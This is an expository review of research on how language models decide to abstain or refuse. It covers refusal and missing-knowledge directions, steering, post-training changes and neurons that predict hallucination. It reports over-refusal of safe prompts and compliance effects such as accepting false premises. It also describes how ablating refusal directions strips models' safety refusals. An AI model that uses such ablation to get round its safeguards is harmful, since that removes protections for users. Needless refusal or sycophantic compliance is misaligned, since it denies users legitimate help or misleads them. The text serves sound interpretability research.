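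Itai and colleagues used the same matched pairs for steering and for comparing the directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm. Each missing-knowledge pair has one question about an invented name and one about a real name.

With *x(q)* for the residual stream at the last token of question *q*, the missing-knowledge direction at a given layer is

*r = (1/64) Σ x(q_invented) − (1/64) Σ x(q_real)*

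*d = r / ‖r‖*

This direction captures whatever sets invented names apart from real ones, which may include an inclination to decline.

Steering with these directions worked mainly in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, and the pattern was nearly identical whether or not the model reasoned before answering. Steering also worked in Llama 3.2 3B, where larger multiples of the directions had larger effects.

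Steering along one direction could also change abstention on other kinds of questions. The missing-knowledge and harm directions each affected all three kinds of abstention, while the ambiguity direction affected abstention on missing knowledge but not on harm. For example, when asked who plays Susie Trenton, a made-up character, in the film *When We First Met*, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that it could recall no such character. After the researchers subtracted the harm direction, it named a made-up actress, Emily Lacey.

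That last result may have occurred because Qwen3-4B refused every harmful request in the test without steering, and weak steering away from refusal could easily leave those refusals intact.

The missing-knowledge and harm directions had a cosine of 0.19, with each taken at the layer where it worked best. The cosine was 0.16 for ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 for ambiguity and harm. All three are well above the roughly 0.02 typical of random vectors, so the overlap is real but small. It could still matter, because subtracting 16 units along the harm direction also moves the residual stream about 3 units (16 × 0.19) back along the missing-knowledge direction, and Itai and colleagues saw noticeable effects even from small multiples.

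### Why estimates of the overlap differ

*Two Refusals or One*, a 2026 workshop paper by Aaliyan, reports that the cosine between the safety and "epistemic" (missing-knowledge) directions in Llama 3.1 8B never exceeded 0.183. Aaliyan concludes that the two behaviours don't share a dominant direction. Itai and colleagues take a similar value, 0.19, as evidence of a shared component, and the two conclusions can both be true.

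The behavioural results differ more. When Aaliyan removed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 16%, but abstention on questions the model couldn't answer went from 82% to 88%, a change within the margin of error. In Qwen3-4B, subtracting the harm direction did make the model abstain less often when it lacked the knowledge to answer.

The conflict may arise because removing a direction is a different intervention from subtracting a multiple of it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that harmful requests lie 20 units along the harm direction and questions about nonexistent novels lie 2 units along it. Removing the direction sets both to 0, which is a large change for the requests but a small one for the questions. Subtracting 16 units moves the questions to −14, an unusual value for them, so the result need not reflect how the model normally decides to abstain.

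Removing Aaliyan's epistemic direction had little effect on abstention, even though a classifier separated the two sets of questions perfectly. A low cosine between that direction and the safety direction is therefore weak evidence about whether abstention and safety refusal share a mechanism.

The larger disagreement is with *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which reports much higher cosine similarities.

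| Study | Model | Cosine | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 | Most effective for each direction |
| Aaliyan | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | Average over all layers |
| Aaliyan | Qwen3-8B | −0.04 | Top layer for safety |
| Aaliyan | Gemma 2 9B | 0.12 | Top layer for safety |
| Son and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | Highest cosine |
| Son and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | Highest cosine |
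| Son and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | Highest cosine |

Gemma 2 9B appears twice, with cosines of 0.12 and 0.71, so the choice of model can't explain the gap. The choice of layer probably explains only part of it. Son's team picked the layer with the highest cosine, which was a quarter to halfway through the network, but the cosine stayed high in later layers.

The data probably matter more. Son's team built 213 sets of four questions on the same topic. In the example that guided how they built the sets, one question asks for the phone number of Zane Carter, a character in a novel, and another asks for the number of Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's building. The answerable versions ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office. Both answerable versions replace a person with an institution, so some of the shared direction could represent that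 difference instead of refusal.

The researchers also kept a set of questions only if all six of their models declined the first two and answered the other two. Their directions therefore separate prompts a model is about to decline from prompts it is about to answer. Itai and colleagues instead chose pairs by what a model should do, regardless of what Qwen3-4B did, so their directions probably contain more of the reason for declining and less of the reply itself.

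Son's team also split each direction into a part along the line midway between the two and a part at right angles to it. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1, which they describe as dominant. But this figure follows directly from the cosine *c*:

*shared part = √((1 + c)/2)*

The formula gives 0.71 even for two directions with nothing in common (*c* = 0), so a score of 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds. The score is calculated from the cosine of 0.70 and adds no evidence beyond it.

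Son and colleagues also used classifiers as a more independent test. A classifier trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones 80% to 86% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier trained on the unanswerable questions was right only 58% to 63% of the time on the harmful requests. They conclude that safety refusal relies more on the shared component. A simpler explanation may be that the second classifier learned to spot the invented names in unanswerable questions, which doesn't help it identify harmful requests about real people.

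### The common wording of declining

Safety refusals and abstentions often begin with the same words, which could produce a shared direction even if the model reaches the two decisions separately. Suppose the missing-knowledge direction has 7 units of "start with an apology" and 4 units of "unfamiliar name", while the harm direction has the same 7 units of apology and 4 units of "dangerous request". If these three properties are at right angles to one another, the cosine is

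*49 / (49 + 16) = 0.75*

This is about what Son's team found. Without the apology, the cosine would be zero.

Son and colleagues' own results partly support this reading. When they converted the shared direction at the last layer into words, it favoured "sorry" and "regret" and disfavoured "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". They propose that a model first commits to declining and then specifies why. But the cosine similarity peaked well before the last layers, so wording can explain that peak only if the model starts preparing its reply early. The switch from individuals to institutions could also contribute.

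Behavioural evidence also suggests that a model can be quick to decline without a good grasp of what is wrong with the question. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) asked models to answer from supplied passages or decline with a code for the reason. On the single-document test, GPT-4o failed to decline in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it often gave the wrong reason and declined more than 60% of the answerable questions.

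*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of declining, including hate speech, incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as a person. Cosine similarities between directions in Gemma 2 9B were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding nearly any of the directions made models refuse. The directions differed mainly in the style of response they produced, with some leading to warnings about harm and others to short expressions of confusion.

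The directions have similar effects partly because the steering is strong. With steering, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should decline and at least 93% of those it should answer, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. The direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B-Chat did behave differently, leaving both refusal rates near 50%, the rate the test was designed to produce without steering.

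Removing directions gave more mixed results. Removing a direction built from a single refusal category usually reversed few refusals, while removing one built from all 11 categories reversed 70% to 87%. Joad and colleagues interpret this as a shared core plus features specific to each kind of refusal. None of their categories isolates missing knowledge, so the core may not extend to questions about obscure people.

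### Does safety training raise abstention?

If the spillover hypothesis is right, training on safety data alone should raise abstention on harmless questions. Son and colleagues trained three chat models this way while preparing their main experiment, then tested them on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of ordinary factual questions. All three models had already been through post-training, so the table shows the effect of additional safety training.

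| Model and questions | Abstains | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 17.2% → 32.3% | 63.1% → 48.5% | 19.8% → 19.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 31.4% → 58.1% | 26.5% → 15.1% | 42.1% → 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 24.5% → 40.0% | 45.3% → 39.5% | 30.3% → 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 34.9% → 54.9% | 13.1% → 14.7% | 52.1% → 30.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 12.2% → 41.9% | 68.2% → 45.5% | 19.6% → 12.6% |
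| Gemma 2 9B, Natural Questions | 39.8% → 53.0% | 26.3% → 18.6% | 33.9% → 28.4% |

Abstention rose by 13 to 30 points in every row, but the extra abstentions often replaced correct answers. On TriviaQA, Llama abstained on 15 more questions out of every 100 and lost almost 15 right answers, while its errors barely changed. Before the training, it had been right on 76% of the questions it attempted, so if it had abstained on 15 more at random, it would have lost only 11 or 12 right answers. Qwen did much better on Natural Questions, with 22 fewer errors and slightly more right answers.

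General damage to the models may explain some of the losses. Accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell by 6 points in Llama and 15 in Gemma. In Qwen it fell by only 1.5 points, and accuracy on maths problems rose by 8.5 points. Qwen is therefore the best evidence that safety training can raise abstention without harming a model's other abilities.

Safety training can make a model say "I don't know" more often without linking harm to unfamiliarity. In the toy model of one neuron, the logit of "I don't know" starts at −1 and the best surname has a logit of 5. Suppose a slightly unfamiliar name adds 5 to the "I don't know" logit. It rises to 4, still below 5, so the model guesses the surname. If safety training also adds 2 to the logit of every apologetic opening, "I don't know" reaches 6 and the model abstains. For a familiar name, the same training raises the logit only from −1 to 1, so the model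 still answers. A general shift like this would mostly affect questions the model was unsure about, which fits the Qwen results better than the Llama results.

The models refused fewer harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, whereas a general shift toward caution should have made them refuse more. On the safe prompts in XSTest, which tests for such mistakes, refusals fell from 26% to 12% in Llama, from 35% to 20% in Qwen and from 83% to 80% in Gemma. The safety data was designed to prevent these mistakes, so the models may have learned to answer such prompts while becoming more cautious on ordinary trivia, which the data probably didn't cover.

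The order of training also mattered. Another version of each model first learned to decline questions beyond its knowledge and then received the safety training. The safety training lowered Llama's abstention rate from 40% to 30% on TriviaQA and from 63% to 41% on Natural Questions. Qwen's rates hardly changed, and Gemma's fell on one dataset and rose on the other. If safety training simply strengthened a shared mechanism, it should have raised abstention here too.

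Training models only to decline questions beyond their knowledge also affected their safety refusals. Refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 26% to 60% for Llama and from 35% to 55% for Qwen, but fell from 83% to 69% for Gemma.

Son's team did not train a comparison model on the same amount of neutral data, so any further fine-tuning might have produced some of these effects. Their starting refusal rate for AdvBench is also hard to believe. They report that the original Llama 3 8B refused only 21% of its harmful requests, although it refused every unsafe prompt in XSTest. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 1% of AdvBench requests succeeded against the same model. The difference suggests a problem with how Son's team generated or judged some of the replies.

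Mahmoud and colleagues also found that making a model more truthful weakened its safety refusals, which shows that truthfulness and refusal can interact. But they measured the model's accuracy on questions about misconceptions, not how often it abstained.

### Stock phrases and the mix of examples

Kim and Kim (*Refuse without Refusal*, 2026) tested the role of wording directly, but only for safety refusals. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the replies in the safety examples. Some replies opened with a stock refusal and then gave reasons, while others gave only the reasons.

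Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the safe XSTest prompts when trained with the stock refusal phrase. Trained without it, the model answered 71% and still complied with only 2% to 6% of harmful requests. A model trained with the phrase declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. The phrase therefore made the model refuse requests that share only surface features with harmful ones.

The same phrase could also spread to questions about unfamiliar names, but Kim and Kim did not test factual questions. Measuring abstention in their models would separate the effect of wording from that of safety content, because the harmful requests and the reasons for refusing them stay the same. If the rise in abstention disappeared along with the stock phrase, a shared opening would be the likely cause.

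Spillover also depends on what else is in the training set. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), safety training without harmless examples caused very high over-refusal, and adding 100 harmless examples reduced it substantially. Developers normally mix safety examples with far more ordinary ones, so a test on safety data alone may show more spillover than a full post-training run would cause.

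### Overlap without a causal link

Even a high cosine would not show that safety training caused the rise in abstention, because every direction in the table comes from a model that had already been through post-training. The same overlap could appear if examples of "I don't know" caused the whole rise and safety training later reused the same words. The overlap could also predate both kinds of training, since Joad and colleagues cite earlier evidence that base models already refuse some requests and that fine-tuning amplifies this behavior.

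In the versions that Son's team trained on both kinds of refusal, overlap and abstention were loosely connected. During training, abstention on TriviaQA rose from 17% to 30% in Llama, from 25% to 44% in Qwen and from 12% to 24% in Gemma, while the cosine between the two directions fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.75 in Llama and Qwen and from 0.71 to 0.70 in Gemma.

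## What does post-training change inside the model?

Most of the circuits and directions described so far come from models that had already been post-trained, including all ten in which Nguyen and colleagues found the commit-abstain circuit. Studies that compare the inside of the same model before and after tuning find that the base model's stored facts stay largely where they were, while the direction that controls safety refusal changes a great deal. They also find that the weights change in almost every layer. Of these studies, only Ling and colleagues' comparison of Olmo checkpoints measures abstention before and after tuning, so the others provide only indirect evidence about it.

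### Facts and truth

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compares base models with models tuned by SFT only and models that went through every post-training stage. Most of its results are for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

Researchers first used activation patching to find where the models store facts. The model sees four labelled examples, then judges whether a statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France" is true. As it does so, the researchers replace its residual stream at one layer and one token with the residual stream from "The city of Paris is in France". If the judgment changes to "true", that location holds information about the fact. Repeating this for every layer and token produces a map of where the network holds that information.

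The maps of the base and tuned Llama models were nearly identical, with correlations of at least 0.979 on all seven sets of statements. Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which hides small differences, but the main locations stayed the same.

Du and colleagues also patched the residual stream from one model into the other. Patching from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, while the reverse often failed. They conclude that tuned models keep the old representations of facts and develop new ones. The base model's later layers apparently can't use some of the new ones.

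The direction that separates true statements from false ones also persisted after tuning. A classifier fitted to the base Llama's activations was about as accurate on the fully tuned model's activations as one fitted to the tuned model, with differences of less than 4 points on six test sets. Steering the tuned model with the base model's direction worked as well as steering it with its own. Results for Llama 2 13B were less consistent. On one set of general facts, the base model's classifier was right 63% of the time, while the tuned model's own classifier was right 79% of the time.

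These tests cover whether a statement is true, not whether the model knows the answer to a question. A signal for unfamiliar names might persist through tuning just as well, but Du's team did not look for one.

### The refusal direction

Du and colleagues found a different result for safety refusal. They computed a direction for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the two tuned models. They then tested whether a direction from one model could control refusal in another. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's fully tuned version, refused harmful requests after they removed a direction and harmless requests after they added one.

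| Source of the direction | Refuses harmful requests, direction removed | Refuses harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The same model | 1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after Tülu SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 95% | 8% |

The third row is the most surprising. The Allen Institute for AI tuned the Tülu model separately from Meta's, yet the directions in the two models were similar enough that one model's direction could make the other model refuse almost everything. Similar training data could explain this, or something in the base model may have shaped both directions.

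The low similarity to the base model could mean that tuning created a new refusal direction, or that the base model's direction was poorly estimated. The base Llama refused only 21% of the harmful requests, and removing its estimated direction lowered this only to 17%. When a model rarely refuses, the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests mostly reflects the subject of the requests.

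The failure to transfer is also only partial. Adding the base direction to the Tülu SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. In Qwen1.5 0.5B, removing the base model's direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, nearly as far as removing the tuned model's own direction (4%). Du and colleagues nevertheless describe this transfer as not very successful. Gemma 2 9B fits their conclusion better, since removing the base direction left refusals at 87%, while removing the tuned model's own direction eliminated them.

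Transferring a refusal direction from a tuned model to its base model works better than the reverse. Du and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a tuned model's refusal direction made its base model refuse. If the base model's later layers can already turn that direction into a refusal, tuning may only have had to make earlier layers produce it when a request is harmful. This would fit the weaker version of the component account, in which post-training connects parts that already exist. None of these studies ran the same test on questions about unfamiliar names.

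### Confidence and entropy neurons

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than their base models with or without the chat format, so the format does not cause their overconfidence. An obvious candidate for the cause would be a few neurons that control confidence.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes such neurons in the last layer of GPT-2, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) finds them in Llama 2 7B as well. They are called entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. An entropy neuron writes a large vector to the residual stream, but in a direction that the output matrix almost ignores, so it raises no particular token. It works through the final rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by its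 size. With *x* for the residual stream, *n* for the neuron's contribution and *W_U* for the output matrix,

*logits = W_U (x + n) / ‖x + n‖ ≈ W_U x / ‖x + n‖*

because *W_U n* is close to zero. The neuron makes the denominator larger and shrinks all the logits together.

Suppose the residual stream has length 5 and gives raw scores of 10 to a surname and 5 to the "I" of "I don't know". Dividing by the length gives logits of 2 and 1, and if these are the only two tokens, the surname has a probability of 73%. If an entropy neuron doubles the length to 10, the logits become 1 and 0.5, and the surname's probability falls to 62%. The surname is still more likely than "I", so a model that always picks the most likely token would guess in both cases, and the entropy neuron can't make it abstain by itself. If the model samples its tokens at random instead, the neuron makes it more likely to pick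 "I".

To find entropy neurons in five pairs of base and tuned models, Du and colleagues took the quarter of each model's last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and picked the ten that affected all tokens most evenly. The two models in each pair shared eight to ten of these neurons, and the measure used to characterise the shared neurons changed by less than 2% of its average. They conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

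The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that tuning barely changed these neurons' output weights. Du's team did not compare how active the neurons were. If tuning changed earlier layers in a way that halved an entropy neuron's activation, the model would become more confident even though the neuron's output weights stayed the same. Measuring the activations in both models on the same questions, or swapping them between the models, would settle this.

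The confidence a model states in words may have a different source. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated statements of confidence to a small set of components in the middle and late layers, and changing only the top ten improved calibration considerably. However, the study tested only tuned models and leaves the comparison with base models to later work. The information needed for better calibration seems to survive tuning, because *BaseCal* (2026) recovers much of it from the tuned model's hidden states, using the base model's confidence as a guide.

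### Neurons that predict a wrong answer

A model can abstain more because whatever pushes it to decline has strengthened or because whatever pushes it to answer has weakened. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that push a model to answer, which they call hallucination-associated neurons.

They asked each model questions from TriviaQA ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining. For each neuron *j*, they measured its share of what its MLP sublayer adds to the residual stream,

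*share_j = ‖h_j‖ / ‖h‖*

where *h* is the sublayer's whole output and *h_j* is the neuron's part of it. They averaged this share over the words that contain the answer, leaving out fillers such as "The answer is". A classifier then learned to predict wrong answers from the shares of all the neurons. Its training included a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which drives most weights to exactly zero. The H-neurons are those left with a positive weight, meaning that they contribute more when the answer is wrong.

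In each of the six tuned models, fewer than 0.1% of neurons qualified as H-neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, about 35 of 348,160 did. The table shows how often a classifier using only the H-neurons was right on new replies, compared with one using the same number of random neurons.

| Model | H-neurons, share of all | TriviaQA: H-neurons | TriviaQA: random | Invented names: H-neurons | Invented names: random |
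|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.035% | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.001% | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.010% | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.018% | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001% | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

Questions about invented names come closest to testing abstention, since the right reply to a question about a medicine that doesn't exist is to decline. The H-neurons classify these replies well in five of the six models, but in Llama 3.1 8B they do worse than random neurons and worse than chance. Gao and colleagues call the neurons robust across all these settings and do not explain the exception. Random neurons score high in Mistral 7B, which suggests that some of these replies are easy to classify, perhaps because an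 invented answer looks so different from an apology.

To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao's team multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant. The models more often accepted false premises (one described the feathers of cats), adopted wrong information from a supplied passage, gave up correct answers when the user doubted them, and followed harmful instructions. Compliance rose by about 3 points for each unit of scaling in the three smaller models and 2.4 points in the three larger ones, with some dips. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to give users what they ask for, and that guessing is one form of it.

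### Did tuning build these neurons?

Gao and colleagues then applied the classifiers from the tuned models, without retraining them, to the corresponding base models. The classifiers predicted wrong answers better than chance in all six models and on all three sets of real questions. For the two Mistral models, the AUROC on TriviaQA was above 0.86.

They also measured how much tuning had changed each neuron's weights. The change for a neuron with weights *w* is

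*Δ = 1 − cos(w_base, w_tuned)*

computed for its input and output weights, put on a common scale and averaged. They ranked all neurons from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least). Neurons picked at random would have an average rank of 0.5. The H-neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. Tuning therefore changed them less than most neurons, although 0.58 is only slightly better than average.

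These results partly support the component account. A small set of neurons carries a good deal of information about when the model is guessing wrongly, and changing their activity changes how readily the model accepts a bad question. But the same neurons already predicted errors in the base model, and tuning changed their weights comparatively little, so tuning doesn't seem to have created or rewritten them.

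Tuning could still have changed how much these neurons matter. The cosine ignores length, so *Δ* would be zero even if tuning had halved all of a neuron's output weights. Changes in earlier layers could also have made the neurons less active. Gao and colleagues note that activations often shift so much during tuning that a fixed cut-off from the tuned model would be unreliable in the base model, so they used AUROC instead. They scaled the neurons only in tuned models. In the base models, the neurons predict wrong answers, but nobody has shown that they help cause those answers.

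### Stand-ins for the H-neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The classifiers again predicted which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.81 for Gemma on TriviaQA and 0.97 on biomedical questions. But 19 of the 22 neurons found in Gemma across three sets of questions correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had left out.

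The penalty used to select the neurons can leave out neurons that are as informative as the ones it keeps. If two neurons always rise and fall together, a classifier can use either one, and the penalty is no larger if it puts all the weight on one than if it divides the weight between them. Small chance differences in the data may determine which one it selects. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, the selected sets overlapped only moderately. When they switched to a penalty that divides weight among correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons stayed near the top of the ranking. No neuron appeared in the results for all three sets of questions.

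The causal effects were small. Setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. Silencing neurons associated with wrong answers would not be expected to lower accuracy, but there are two plausible reasons it did. Cavus and colleagues also kept neurons with negative weights, which are associated with right answers. They also counted refusals as wrong, so a model that had become more willing to say "I don't know" would have lost accuracy. The results don't include abstention rates, which would be needed to separate these explanations.

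H-neurons may also differ by subject. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in six fields, including law, finance and computer security. Classifiers based on H-neurons averaged an AUROC of 0.783 in the field they came from but only 0.563 in other fields, which is close to chance. Cavus and colleagues found better transfer, between 0.63 and 0.87, but all three of their question sets consist of questions with short factual answers.

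The H-neurons are therefore best understood as a sample from a larger group of neurons that carry overlapping signals. This weakens the case for a tiny set of dedicated components more than it weakens the claim that the signal predates tuning, because the second claim does not depend on which neurons in the group a classifier picks.

### How widely the weights change

The distributed account predicts that tuning changes weights throughout the network. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints and counted the weights that had stayed the same to within 0.00001. SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while preference training and reinforcement learning changed far fewer weights.

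Their comparison includes DPO on the Tülu 3 models, the training stage where Kirichenko and colleagues measured the largest gain in abstention. DPO changed only 18.6% of the weights in the 8B model and 4.8% in the 70B model.

That is still about 1.5 billion weights in the smaller model and 3.4 billion in the larger one, spread across each model. In the DPO model that Mukherjee and colleagues examined in detail, almost every layer and every type of matrix had a similar share of changed weights. Only the small rescaling parameters between sublayers stayed nearly fixed. The changes to each matrix also had nearly the maximum possible rank, 99.8% of it on average for the 8B Tülu model. Rank counts the independent directions in which a matrix has changed, so a rank-1 change could affect the residual stream along only one direction. High rank does not mean that all these directions matter equally,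 because adding tiny random changes to a large rank-1 change would also produce a full-rank matrix.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated DPO, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting model had almost the same weights as the fully trained one and did at least as well on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Changing the other weights was evidently unnecessary for this training. The experiment does not separate the weights that affect abstention from those that affect tone, formatting or anything else DPO taught.

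Some of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that this format loses any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.0256 would need to change by about 0.0001 to register. Reinforcement learning uses low learning rates, so most individual updates fall below this limit. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) finds only weak sparsity in the more precise 32-bit weights that the training program keeps.

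Rounding does not make the published comparison wrong. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) repeats the count with a method designed for bfloat16 and again finds a large gap, with 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged after SFT and 36% to 92% after reinforcement learning. Changes lost to rounding also can't affect the behaviour of the rounded model that people download. But because of rounding, a count of unchanged weights depends partly on the learning rate and the number format, which makes it a weaker measure of how many weights the training would otherwise have changed.

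*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most of the changes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards fall in the intermediate layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly across layers. Even changes concentrated in the intermediate layers would involve many layers. Neither result shows where abstention changed, because changing one influential weight could affect it more than changing many others.

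### Moving tuned activations into the base model

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, took a more direct approach, copying activations from the tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B into its base version one layer at a time and measuring how much this raised the probability of replies that people preferred. The effect was concentrated around layer 8, in the middle of the network. This is weak evidence for a local change, because the study covers one small model and 80 pairs of replies, none chosen to test abstention. Copying a whole layer's activations also carries over everything that earlier layers have computed, so a peak at layer 8 doesn't show that tuning changed layer 8.

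Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, separated the activations into features first. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It gives each feature *j* one activation *f_j* but two directions, one for each model:

*h_base ≈ Σ f_j d_j,base*

*h_tuned ≈ Σ f_j d_j,tuned*

A feature appears to be specific to tuning if its direction has almost no length in the base model but a substantial length in the tuned one. The original training method for crosscoders made many features look specific to tuning when they weren't, because it could shrink a direction to zero even when the base model used it. Minder and colleagues changed the method and tested how well the remaining features could explain the base model's activations.

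Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 2B. In the middle layer of the same model, some features are specific to the chat version. These include features for the limits of the model's knowledge, information missing from a request, false statements by the user and several kinds of refusal. Pretraining may therefore supply the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names, while tuning adds features for situations in which an assistant should decline.

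To measure how much the features matter, the researchers took the base model's activations and added the tuned directions of a chosen set *S*:

*h_S = h_base + Σ f_j d_j,tuned* (for *j* in *S*)

They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how far the output predictions still were from the chat model's normal ones. Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap over full replies and 78% over tokens 2 to 10. Of the 3,176 features most specific to tuning, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap over those early tokens, while the other half closed only 6%.

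Over 1,500 features thus account for much of the difference near the start of a reply, where it usually becomes clear whether the model will answer. That is a limited set but not a small one, and it covers everything that changed, from politeness to summarising. The measurement also leaves out the first token of the reply, which often determines whether the model abstains. The experiment used the chat model's later layers, so it doesn't show whether the base model would start to decline if it received the same features.

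About 40% of the features specific to tuning are active mainly on the tokens that mark the chat format. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those tokens alone worked about as well as adding the more specific half of the features. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the chat format in Claude 3.5 Haiku feed directly into the "can't answer" features.

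Minder and colleagues point out that their method can't show whether tuning created a feature or made an existing one active in new situations. The base model could already have had a feature for the limits of knowledge, used, for example, in dialogue where a character admits ignorance. The same uncertainty applies to the refusal direction.

### How easily later training erases abstention

A little more training on an unrelated subject can make a tuned model worse at declining questions it can't answer, which suggests that tuning didn't build a robust mechanism for declining. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took tuned models that reliably declined such questions, taught them a set of new facts, and then asked them unrelated questions that no model could answer. Two of the fact sets, PISTOL and TOFU, are fictional, and the third covers news from the first half of 2025. The table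 shows how often Llama 3 8B Instruct still acknowledged that it didn't know, as judged by people.

| Training method | After PISTOL | After TOFU | After news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Replay of unanswerable questions | 80.6% | 48.7% | 65.4% |
| SEAT | 95.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning eliminated abstention completely in both Llama and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Before the training, Llama said it was not aware of any death announced by Kevin Farrell on April 21, 2025, a date after its training data ended. After learning the fictional PISTOL facts, it replied that a 14-year-old boy had died. The correct answer is Pope Francis. LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small added matrices, reduced abstention almost as much. Its changes have low rank by design, so changing relatively few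 directions is enough to erase most abstention.

Kang and colleagues' account of unfamiliar training questions predicts this, because every new fact pairs an unfamiliar question with a specific answer.

SEAT, which stands for sparse entity-aware tuning, counters this in two ways. It freezes a random 80% of the weights. It also makes a copy of each training example with an invented name in place of the real subject, and penalises the model if its predictions on the copy differ from those of the original model:

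*L = L_facts + γ L_copies*

Here *L_facts* is the ordinary training loss, *L_copies* measures the difference on the copies, and *γ* sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still learn a fact about one person, but it is penalized if it starts inventing similar facts about others. After PISTOL, freezing alone preserved abstention on 80.6% of the questions, the penalty alone on 63.0%, and both together on 95.4%. The models still learned nearly all the new facts and continued to answer ordinary factual questions.

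Shen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning removed the visible separation between known and unknown subjects in the last layer. They attribute the loss to activations that drift too far from their original positions. But the model prepares its next word in the last layer, so if it now answers every question, activations there will look more alike regardless of what happened in earlier layers. The signal for unfamiliarity could still be intact in those earlier layers.

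The freezing results also provide little evidence about where abstention is located in the network. Choosing the frozen weights for their importance to abstention, instead of at random, raised the figure for freezing alone from 80.6% to 90.5%. Some weights evidently matter more than others, but the frozen 80% of the network is far too large a share to identify a component. A better test of the component account would be to freeze only the most important 1% and compare the result with that of freezing a random 1%.

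Fine-tuning the same base model with different methods can also change which parts of the network compute safety refusal. If the same is true of abstention, a circuit found in one model might not exist in another that has the same base and declines the same questions.
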